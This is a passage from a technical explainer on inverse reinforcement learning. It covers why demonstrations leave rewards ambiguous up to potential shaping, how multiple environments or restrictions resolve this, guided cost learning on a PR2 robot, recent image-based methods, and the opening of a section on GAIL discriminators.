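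## What demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward

Ten trips past the wet floor were too few to estimate two weights reliably, but more trips would have fixed that. If the reward can instead be any function of the state and action, as it roughly can with a large neural network, many different rewards predict exactly the same behaviour. Even unlimited, perfect demonstrations in one environment can't show which of them is correct. The choice makes no difference while the robot stays in that environment, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere.

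### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described the main family of such rewards. They were studying how to add extra rewards that speed up training without changing which behaviour is best. Take any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, and for each step from $s$ to $s'$ add the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

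$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel. Each step contributes the potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so over $T$ steps

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the usual convention sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. This change is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best under any dynamics.

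The invariance to shaping also holds for the entropy-regularised demonstrator of MaxEnt IRL, whose bonus for randomness doesn't depend on the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves this case and shows that shaping lowers the value of each state by that state's potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a converse for ordinary reinforcement learning, showing that when nothing is known about the dynamics, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number.

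A designer can introduce shaping by accident. Suppose the wet-floor model had a third feature, the number of metres each step brings the robot closer to the door. This feature is potential shaping, with minus the distance to the door as the potential. Its total over each of the three routes is the distance from the start to the door, so its weight does not affect the share of trips the model predicts for each route. The weight therefore could not be learned from any number of trips.

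### A reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom is left. They assume an entropy-regularised demonstrator, finitely many states and actions, and full knowledge of the dynamics, the discount factor and the demonstrator's policy $\pi$. Choose any function $v(s)$ at all. With the temperature set to 1, the reward

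$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

makes $\pi$ the optimal policy and $v$ its value function.

To check this, substitute $v$ for the value function in the soft Bellman equations. The last term of the reward cancels the discounted value of the next state, which leaves $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is then $v(s) + \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$. Since the probabilities sum to one, this equals $v(s)$, as required. The policy is $e^{Q - V} = \pi$. (Cao and colleagues also show that the equations have no other solution when $\gamma$ is below 1.)

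Two rewards built from different choices of $v$ differ by potential shaping, so shaping is the only ambiguity this kind of demonstrator leaves in the reward. For example, with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to one. The remaining 100 are the values $v(s)$.

A strictly optimal demonstrator would leave even more of the reward undetermined than an entropy-regularised one, because it never takes an inferior action and so doesn't show how much worse the alternatives are. An entropy-regularised demonstrator sometimes takes inferior actions, and how often it does so indicates how much worse they are, although the scale of the reward can be determined only if the temperature is known.

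The simplest choice, $v = 0$, gives $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly and makes planning unnecessary, because the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best one. But $v = 0$ still solves the soft Bellman equations under any other dynamics, so an entropy-regularised robot trained on this reward will choose actions with the demonstrator's probabilities in every state, as in behaviour cloning.

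Cao and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the continuous states and actions that robots have. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theorem to this case for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus arbitrary changes at states and actions that the demonstrator visits with probability zero. The paper's demonstrator sometimes tries every action, so the zero-probability states are those that no policy could reach from the starting positions. Human demonstrators are more careful, and someone who never tips the plate provides no direct evidence about the reward for a tipped plate, even though the robot could easily tip one.

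Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. This applies only to the combinations of weights that the demonstrations determine. They don't determine the weight on progress towards the door, so more trips would not make that weight less uncertain.

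### The changed room

A robot starts in a room with two doors. The left door leads to state $s_1$ and the right door to state $s_2$, and both states lead to the exit. The robot earns a reward of 1 for leaving $s_2$ and 0 for every other step, with no discounting. Going right is therefore worth 1 and going left 0, so an entropy-regularised demonstrator with temperature 1 goes right 73% of the time.

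If $s_1$ has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for going left, which enters $s_1$, rises from 0 to 5, and the reward for leaving $s_1$ becomes −5. The total reward along the left-hand path is still 0, so the demonstrations fit this reward just as well.

Now the room changes so that "left" leads straight to the exit. The robot keeps its learned reward, in which "left" earns 5. It no longer passes through $s_1$, where it would lose that 5, so it prefers left, which totals 5, to right, which totals 1. Under the true reward, it should still go right.

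This is consistent with the proof that shaping is safe under any dynamics, because the proof concerns a reward that depends on the next state. In the rebuilt room, "left" leads to the exit, which has a potential of 0, so a recalculated shaping term would be 0. But the robot stored a single number for "left" in the starting state, calculated for a room in which "left" leads to $s_1$. The learning algorithm returns only the sum of the true reward and the shaping term, so nobody can recalculate the shaping term for the rebuilt room.

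The table compares four rewards that fit the original demonstrations equally well. The last three columns give the total for going right minus the total for going left. In the swapped room, "left" leads to $s_2$ and "right" leads to $s_1$.

| Reward | Left | Right | Leave $s_1$ | Leave $s_2$ | Original room | Left exits directly | Swapped room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
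| Potential 5 at $s_1$ | 5 | 0 | −5 | 1 | 1 | −4 | −11 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.31 | −0.31 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest sum of squares | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

A learning algorithm would be unlikely to arrive at a potential as extreme as 5. The last row is closer to what an algorithm with a penalty on large rewards would return. That reward works in the rebuilt room, but in the swapped room it makes the robot indifferent between the better way and the worse one. The penalty narrows the choice to a single reward, but by a criterion unrelated to what the demonstrator wanted.

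### Watching the demonstrator somewhere else

Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations in a second environment can remove the ambiguity, provided the demonstrator has the same reward in both. Each environment determines the reward up to its own unknown value function, $v_1$ or $v_2$. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives one equation for each state and action:

$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s' \mid s,a)\, v_1(s') - v_2(s) + \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s' \mid s,a)\, v_2(s') = \log \frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}.$$

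With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If the environments are different enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. The scale is determined too, because the temperature is known. There may also be no reward that satisfies all the equations, which would be a sign that the demonstrator wanted different things in the two environments or doesn't fit the model.

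The two environments can also have the same dynamics but different discount factors. A demonstrator with a higher discount factor gives more weight to later rewards, so comparing demonstrations from the two environments helps to separate immediate rewards from future ones.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether two environments are different enough. The coefficients on the left-hand side of the equations form a matrix with a row for each state and action and two columns for each state. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations, is $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The rank is one less than the number of columns because no behaviour can reveal the constant.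 For three environments, the required rank of the corresponding matrix is $3|\mathcal{S}| - 1$. The matrix contains only dynamics and discount factors, so a team can run the test before recording any demonstrations.

Two environments are often enough, but they can fall short, as in the room example. Suppose the demonstrator also works in the rebuilt room, where "left" bypasses $s_1$. Comparing the two rooms fixes the reward for leaving $s_1$ at 0, but one could still move any amount of reward between "right" and leaving $s_2$. Ruling that out requires a third room, in which "right" bypasses $s_2$. Even then, adding the same amount to the rewards for "left" and "right" would change nothing, since the robot makes exactly one of these moves in every attempt.

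Cao and colleagues warn that even when the rank test shows that the equations have a unique solution, they may be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Suppose that "left" bypasses $s_1$ only 5% of the time in the second room. With 500 demonstrations in each room, the estimated log odds of going right have a standard error of about 0.1 per room, or 0.14 for the difference between rooms. The reward for leaving $s_1$ is found by dividing that difference by 0.05, which raises the standard error to about 2.9, when the whole task is worth 1. If "left" always bypassed $s_1$, the standard error would be 0.14. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank itself is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics, and they give a separate condition for that case.

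Some parts of a reward can't be determined from demonstrations, no matter how many environments they come from. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks with an exogenous variable, which changes over time but isn't affected by the robot's actions or the rest of the state. Daylight in a kitchen is an example. Adding a bonus for darkness would raise every policy's return equally, so we can't tell from behaviour whether the demonstrator's reward includes one. A mistake about the bonus would matter only if the robot could change the light, for example by closing the blinds.

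### Choosing the experiments

If the learner can choose the environments, it can pick ones that reveal what it doesn't yet know about the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers the extreme case, in which the learner can set the dynamics freely. It assumes that the demonstrator is strictly optimal and that the reward depends only on the state. In the first phase, the learner pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other, which reveals which of the two has the higher reward. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.

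In the second phase, the demonstrator can stay in a given state or accept a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the demonstrator is indifferent gives the state's reward relative to those two. The experimenter can do this for all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the desired precision. About 20 experiments would be enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the range between the worst and best.

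Demonstrations from a strictly optimal demonstrator don't determine the scale of the reward or a constant added to it. The scale can't be inferred because such a demonstrator makes no random errors. The method also has to assume that the demonstrator wants something, to exclude the all-zero reward.

In practice, experimenters have a limited set of environments. For this case, the same paper proposes choosing the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. The test used a 10-by-10 maze in which the experimenter could build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. With a single environment, even the best result across 100 random mazes and a range of penalty settings was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

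*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version of this approach, for entropy-regularised demonstrators. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how sensitive the best policy in each environment is to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain, and selects the environment with the greatest sensitivity for the next demonstration.

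The measure of success is regret, the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one. The worst regret over the available environments falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the temperature is known. A wrong temperature adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality under the assumed model.

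Demonstrations can't determine any part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. This does no harm in those environments, but in a new one the learned reward may have a bias that further demonstrations in the available environments can't remove.

### Restricting the reward

Assumptions about the reward can partly replace extra environments. The fewer features the reward can depend on, the less there is to identify. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for identifying such a reward from two environments, and when it holds, even the additive constant can be determined. The constant remains free only if some combination of the features has the same value for every state and action, since otherwise adding a constant would produce a reward the model cannot represent. Under some conditions on the dynamics, making the reward depend only on the state also removes much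 of the ambiguity.

Another option is to assume that the reward doesn't change during a task with a deadline. With one step left, only the immediate reward and a known final reward matter to the demonstrator, whereas earlier in the task later rewards matter too. Cao and colleagues prove that comparing behaviour at different times can determine the reward up to a constant within a single environment. This requires that the demonstrator can reach every state in the same number of steps, and that the possible action sequences vary enough in how long they spend in each state. The learner also needs to know the policy at each time step, which takes many more demonstrations than estimating a single policy.

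The strictest assumption is that the demonstrator is trying to reach one particular state. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* trains a simulated robot to reach arbitrary goal states, and then infers the goal $g$ from a single demonstration $\tau$ using Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid \tau) \propto \frac{P(g)}{Z_g} \exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

Here $r_g$ rewards reaching $g$, and $Z_g$ is the partition function for that goal. Dividing by $Z_g$ corrects for how easy each goal is to reach. Someone carrying plates to a rack may spend most of the time above the counter, and without the correction the counter could look like the goal. The paper proves that the method infers the correct distribution over goals if the demonstrator has such a distribution.

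The form of the reward fixes its constant and scale, so the only remaining uncertainty is which state is the goal. A goal also transfers more easily than a table of rewards, since the robot can work out how to reach it under the new dynamics. But many tasks aren't about reaching a state, and racking a plate gently is only partly about where the plate ends up. The method can still handle some of these tasks. When the goal could include the body velocity of a simulated four-legged robot, the method imitated running, jumping and flipping with less regret than two earlier methods.

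### What a robotics team can arrange

Robotics teams can change the physical set-up of a task, but they can't set a person's discount factor or choose the probability that a half-racked plate ends up racked. Villin and colleagues point out that a lab can easily vary the initial placement, mass or friction of objects, whereas every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

These changes aren't equally useful. Moving the plate to a new starting position helps determine the reward in states that earlier demonstrations never visited, because the new demonstrations pass through some of them. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity from shaping, because the shaping terms cancel from any starting position as long as the dynamics are the same.

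Changing the mass or friction alters the dynamics, but mainly while the robot is touching the object. A potential goes undetected if its expected value after each action is the same in both environments. The arm moves through free air in the same way whatever the friction of the plate, so a potential that depends only on the arm's posture would go undetected. That could matter if the team later moved the reward to a different arm. Demonstrations on both arms would help, if the two arms can share a description of states and actions. It would be simpler to leave the arm's posture out of the reward, as long as it doesn't matter to the task.

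The rank test needs a finite list of states and known dynamics, so it suits small or simulated problems better than a real arm. For rewards built from features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis suggests a more practical check, using a matrix that describes how strongly the best policy responds to small changes in the feature weights. The matrix has one row and one column per feature, and a team with a simulator could estimate it for a dozen features. If the policy doesn't respond to a small change in some combination of weights, demonstrations in that environment can't determine that combination.

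Restricting the reward takes less work than any of this, but the demonstrator's actual reward has to satisfy the restriction. If the demonstrator cares about something the features leave out, the equations may still have a unique solution, but it will be the wrong reward.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) compares the changes to a reward that would leave the data the same with the changes that are acceptable for a given application. The ambiguity is harmless if every change that leaves the data the same is acceptable for the application. Shaping, for example, does no harm when the reward is used to train a policy for the environment of the demonstrations, since every shaped version of the reward has the same best policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise distinguish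 imitation in the same environment, which only requires the resulting behaviour to be right, from transfer to a new environment, which depends on the reward itself.

But the environment counts as the same only if the dynamics and the discount factor are unchanged and the robot reaches no states that the demonstrations left out. A dish-racking robot that keeps its arm, its rack and its usual plates nearly meets these conditions. Fitting a gripper that lets plates slip would change the dynamics, so the team would need to check the learned reward again before training on it.

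## Estimating the reward when the dynamics are unknown

The exact MaxEnt algorithm requires a list of all the states and a model of the dynamics. Neither was available for the PR2 with its plate. Its state consisted of 32 continuous numbers, so dividing each into only ten intervals would give $10^{32}$ states, and nobody had a model of the contact between the plate and the rack. The partition function becomes an integral over every possible five-second motion of 100 time steps, which no program can compute exactly without the dynamics.

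### Weighting sampled trajectories

Guided cost learning, the method that Finn and colleagues used on the PR2, estimates the partition function from motions the robot has actually made. It learns a total cost $c_\theta(\tau)$ for each trajectory, whose MaxEnt probability is then $e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}/Z$. Fitting the cost to $N$ demonstrations means minimising their average negative log probability:

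$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log Z, \qquad Z = \int e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}\, d\tau.$$

Only $\log Z$ is hard to compute. Suppose the robot draws $M$ trajectories from a distribution with a known density $q(\tau)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the integral into an average over these samples:

$$Z = \int q(\tau)\, \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\, d\tau \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

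This technique is called importance sampling. Differentiating the estimated objective gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla c_\theta(\tau_i) - \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\, \nabla c_\theta(\tau_j).$$

As in the exact method, the gradient compares the demonstrations with what the model predicts, but weighted samples now approximate the prediction. Each update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the samples, especially those with large weights.

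Suppose the robot has sampled one trajectory with a cost of 1 and a density of 0.5, and another with a cost of 3 and a density of 0.1. Their weights are $e^{-1}/0.5 \approx 0.74$ and $e^{-3}/0.1 \approx 0.50$, or 0.60 and 0.40 after normalising. Under the model, the first trajectory is 7.4 times as likely as the second. But the robot is also five times as likely to sample it, and dividing by the density corrects for this. Without the correction, the normalised weights would be 0.88 and 0.12.

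It may seem that the robot can't know $q(\tau)$ without knowing the dynamics, since the probability of a trajectory depends on both. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the dynamics cancel. With random dynamics, both the MaxEnt formula and the sampling density contain the factor $\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, so

$$\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau)} \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

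The program needs only the probabilities with which the robot's own policy chose its actions, which are known. The samples reflect the physics because the result of each motion depends on the real plate and rack. However, the numerator uses the 2008 formula, so the estimate also gives too much weight to lucky outcomes.

### Sampling from a fixed distribution

Boularias and colleagues' relative entropy IRL draws all its samples from one policy chosen in advance. It searches for the distribution over trajectories closest to that of a baseline policy, while matching the demonstrator's average features to within a tolerance. The solution multiplies the baseline probability of each trajectory by the exponential of its reward, which is again a weighted sum of features.

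In one test, on a 50-by-50 grid where moves often failed, this method learned a reward close to the true one from 10 demonstrations and only 10 random trajectories. MaxEnt IRL with a dynamics model learned from data missed the high reward at the goal because its model was inaccurate. Another test used a simulated version of the children's game in which a player swings a ball on a string into a cup. With 10 recorded human demonstrations and 1,000 sampled trajectories, policies trained on the learned reward caught the ball every time. However, the setup made the task easier in two ways. One of the features was whether the ball was in the cup, which nearly defines the task, and the policy search started from slightly degraded human movements.

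A fixed sampler works only if it often produces trajectories that are likely under the model. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proved that the number of samples needed is roughly $e^D$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the sampling distribution. With far fewer samples, the estimate of $Z$ will probably be too low. The divergence adds up over the time steps of a motion. For 100 steps, a divergence of 0.05 per step requires about 150 samples, or 12 minutes of five-second motions. A divergence of 0.1 per step requires about 22,000 samples, or more than 30 hours.

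### The guided cost learning loop

The best sampling distribution for estimating $Z$ is $q(\tau) = e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}/Z$. Every weight then equals $Z$, so a single sample would give $Z$ exactly. Nobody can choose this distribution in advance, because the robot is still learning the cost. Finn and colleagues therefore update the sampling distribution as the cost changes.

The robot starts with a controller, a simple policy that sets the torques to a linear function of the state plus random noise. The program fits this controller to roughly track the average demonstration. The robot runs the controller a few times and adds the recordings to a pool of all its attempts so far. The program updates the cost using the demonstrations and this pool, then improves the controller a little under the new cost, and the robot tries again. Earlier methods had to find the best policy for each candidate cost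 before they could improve the cost. This method uses the same attempts to improve both the cost and the controller, which makes it practical on a physical robot.

To improve the controller when the dynamics are unknown, the program fits a linear approximation of them to the recent attempts at each time step and computes the best controller for that approximation. It also limits how much the new controller can differ from the old one, because a large change would take the robot out of the region where the approximation holds and would rely too heavily on a cost function that is still poor.

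The controller minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[c_\theta(\tau)] - H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the sampling distribution. This equals the divergence of $q$ from the ideal distribution, minus $\log Z$, which doesn't depend on $q$. Improving the robot's behaviour and improving its samples are therefore the same problem. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that the whole procedure is equivalent to training a particular form of generative adversarial network.

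But the required sample size depends on this divergence taken in the opposite direction. Suppose passing an obstacle on the left or on the right has the same cost, and the controller always goes left. Its divergence from the ideal distribution is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, yet its samples will never include a route on the right, however many are drawn.

Including the demonstrations among the samples helps with this and also prevents a more basic failure. With a single demonstration of cost 1 and the two sampled trajectories from the earlier example, the objective is $1 + \ln 0.617 \approx 0.52$. If the network lowers the demonstration's cost to −10 without changing the samples' costs, the objective falls to −10.48, and it can keep falling without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently with small batches of samples. If the demonstration also counts as a sample, lowering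 its cost raises the estimate of $Z$. With a density of 0.5 for the demonstration, the objective can't go below $-\ln(3 \times 0.5) \approx -0.41$.

The importance weights require the probability density of the demonstrations, which is unknown, so the program fits a Gaussian distribution to them. For the robot's own attempts, which come from a series of different controllers, it averages the densities under all of those controllers. In a test on a simulated point mass with a known true distribution, the Gaussian approximation did little harm to the results. Leaving out either the importance weights or the entropy term still gave the right average motion, but there was far too much variation around it without the weights and none without the entropy term.

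### What the regularisers assume

The cost function on the PR2 was a neural network, so many different costs, including shaped versions of one another, could fit the same few demonstrations. Finn and colleagues added two penalties that favour some of these costs over others. Writing $c_t$ for the cost at time step $t$, they are

$$g_{\text{lcr}} = \sum_t \big[(c_{t+1} - c_t) - (c_t - c_{t-1})\big]^2, \qquad g_{\text{mono}} = \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c_t - c_{t-1} - 1)\big]^2.$$

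The first penalty applies to both demonstrations and samples, and makes the cost change at a steady rate over time. Using it assumes that the situation never suddenly becomes much better or worse during the task. This assumption is questionable for placing a plate, which is either in its slot or not, although slowly changing costs were good enough for all the tasks tested.

The second applies only to demonstrations and is meant to make the cost fall throughout. It assumes that the task consists of reaching a goal and that the demonstrator is always getting closer to it. Stirring a pot doesn't fit, because the arm keeps returning to the same states. (The printed formula is looser than this description, since it penalises a step only if the cost rises by more than 1.)

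In simulated reaching and peg insertion, the first penalty improved performance in all four settings and the second in three. Without the first penalty, the arm never got the peg into the hole. Both penalties encode a belief about how progress towards the goal looks over time, so a team that uses them is supplying part of the reward by hand.

### Plates and almonds

The PR2 experiments compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL, using the same kind of neural-network cost and the same penalties for both. The main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, but an appendix gives 20 for the dish task. In the pouring task, the robot had to tip 15 almonds from one cup into another, and the score is the share that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

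| Task and cost function | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, jointly learned controller | Guided cost learning, new controller for the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | n/a |

Both methods used about the same number of samples on the dish task, 100 for relative entropy IRL and 90 for guided cost learning, so the difference probably comes from where the samples lay. Simulated comparisons support this. More samples generally didn't help the fixed samplers, since the extra ones came from the same distribution. Even the adaptive estimate of $Z$ was probably rough, although the cost was evidently still good enough to train on. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, 90 samples are enough only for a total divergence of about 4.5, which is very little when spread over 100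 time steps.

For pouring, the fairest comparison is between 34% and 10%, because relative entropy IRL produces only a cost, and a controller then has to be trained on it from scratch, as in the last column. Most of the apparent advantage on this task came from learning the cost and the controller together.

The affine cost replaced the network's learned features with the raw state, so the cost was a quadratic function of position, angle and speed. Such a function can make the preferred tilt of the cup change in proportion to its distance from the target, but it can't easily express that the cup should stay upright until it reaches the target and then tip, which is plausibly why no almonds reached the target.

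The gap between 84.7% and 34% shows that the cost was accurate only near the trajectories sampled while the robot was learning it. During joint learning, if the controller finds a motion whose cost is wrongly low, that motion is added to the samples and the next update raises its cost. These corrections stop once the cost is finished. A new controller then passes through states that neither the demonstrations nor the earlier samples covered, where the network's output is an extrapolation. Finn and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and suggest that on hard tasks one can simply keep the controller and discard the cost. That makes the method more a way to imitate the demonstrator than a way to obtain a reusable reward.

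The dish cost didn't have this problem, probably because its inputs were the gripper's pose and velocity relative to the target slot, so a plate approaching a different slot produced the same inputs. For pouring, the robot had to find the target cup with its camera. The pouring cost received the coordinates of visual feature points, which a separate network had learned to extract from images of the demonstrations. Some of the drop to 34% may reflect poor use of these visual features, but two cup positions are too few to distinguish between the explanations.

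### Rewards from camera images

Finn and colleagues also tried to learn the cost directly from pixels and failed, because too many cost functions fit the demonstrations. Demonstration images can also look very different from images of the robot's own attempts, particularly when a person guides the arm by hand. A cost network could then fit the data by detecting the person.

Four years later, Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, still called IRL with a learned dynamics model an open problem for real manipulation. Their method reduced each image to a few keypoints and used a pretrained model to predict how the robot's actions would move them. It planned a motion under the current cost, compared the predicted keypoints with the demonstrated ones, and adjusted the cost to shrink the difference, so it needed no partition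 function. The method worked on two basic tasks with a Kuka arm, but it learned only the weights of the cost, whose form was fixed as a weighted distance to the keypoints in a goal image.

Driving has been easier than manipulation. In *CREStE*, Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) trained a small wheeled robot to follow pavements and crossings without a detailed map. A network turns camera and laser-scanner data into a reward for each cell of a grid around the robot. Moves are only between neighbouring cells, so the unknown contact dynamics that make manipulation difficult don't arise. On a 1.9-kilometre route in an unfamiliar area, the robot needed one human intervention. The next-best method needed 48 and ran out of time after 1.3 kilometres.

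The training data were three hours of expert driving plus examples of unacceptable paths. Wherever the learned reward led to a different path from the expert's, the program generated alternatives and a person marked the unacceptable ones. These labels cut interventions by about 70%. They provide information about places that a careful demonstrator never visits.

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) presents the first IRL method to learn manipulation from images on real robot arms from scratch. The method, MPAIL2, receives recordings of the robot's sensor readings while a person operated it, but not the actions. It learns a compressed description of the 64-by-64-pixel images, a model of how actions change that description, and a reward that is higher on the demonstrations than on the robot's own data.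 Before each action, the robot uses the model to compare possible plans. The reward is trained adversarially and doesn't involve estimating a partition function from samples.

MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes, with a success rate of 82%. Behaviour cloning reached 12% with the same demonstrations, even though it also received the actions. The 82% is for the best saved version from each run, which the experimenters chose by testing the versions afterwards. The final versions averaged 68%. On block pushing, the best versions succeeded 100% of the time and the final versions 62%, compared with 94% for behaviour cloning. A team that couldn't measure success wouldn't know when to stop training.

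A reinforcement learning baseline scored 0% on every task, probably more because of the short training time and the set-up than because of reinforcement learning itself. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the same algorithm, RLPD, with a learned reward on a Franka arm. After 20 minutes, it succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts at both inserting a peg and opening a box.

Han and colleagues also used what the robot had learned as the starting point for a new task, placing objects in the opposite direction. The best versions then reached 94%, compared with 53% when trained from scratch. But the reward was still being trained during the new task, as it was when the PR2 scored 84.7%, so this result doesn't show that a finished reward can be reused.

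Xu and colleagues do test this, though their method, FLORA, isn't a form of MaxEnt IRL. FLORA tracks points on the gripper and the objects in five demonstrations and describes their motion relative to the objects. A language model then writes a short program that computes progress from this motion, and an optimiser tunes the program's numbers. The robot receives the change in progress as a potential-based shaping reward, on top of a separate signal for success.

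Xu and colleagues froze the box-opening reward and trained new policies on it for 30 minutes each, after moving the box, turning the camera by nearly 45 degrees, or using a different box. The policies succeeded in 15 to 20 of their 20 attempts. This is much better than the PR2's 34%, though the tasks differ and the success signal could correct the learned part of the reward. On the harder task of unscrewing a light bulb, the robot succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts after an hour of training.

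The choice of inputs probably helped here as it did with the dish rack, since a reward based on relative positions changes little when the box moves. The form of the reward mattered too. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that received the same tracked points, the network followed progress through successful attempts slightly better than the program had. But it was worse at ranking successes above partial successes and random motion, with a rank correlation of 0.60 against the simulator's reward, compared with 0.80 for the program. All five demonstrations were successes, so the network had no failures to learn from.

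## Discriminators as reward functions

Guided cost learning requires a probability density for every trajectory it uses, including the demonstrations. Adversarial methods avoid this requirement by training a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour. The policy is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. MPAIL2 used this kind of reward to train robot arms. The form of the discriminator determines whether the reward is useful after training.

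### A classifier that supplies the reward

The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network produces images or other data and a discriminator network estimates the probability that a given item is real. In imitation learning, the policy takes the generator's place. The program runs the policy, mixes the resulting state-action pairs with pairs from the demonstrations, and trains the discriminator $D(s,a)$ to output the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. It then improves the policy a little, using a reward that rises with $D$, and repeats the cycle.

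The discriminator minimises the usual loss for a binary classifier:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))].$$

Suppose a certain pair makes up a share $p_E$ of the demonstrations and a share $p_\pi$ of the policy's data. It contributes $-p_E \log D - p_\pi \log(1-D)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible output for that pair,

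$$D^* = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_\pi}.$$

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) lets the discriminator $D$ be any function of the state and action. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a version in which the reward is $-\log(1-D)$. With the best discriminator, this equals $\log(1 + p_E/p_\pi)$, so the reward depends only on how often the demonstrator produces a state-action pair relative to the policy.

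Take a junction where the demonstrator turns right 80% of the time, and which the policy visits as often as the demonstrator.

| Policy's share of right turns | $D$, right | $D$, left | Reward, right | Reward, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

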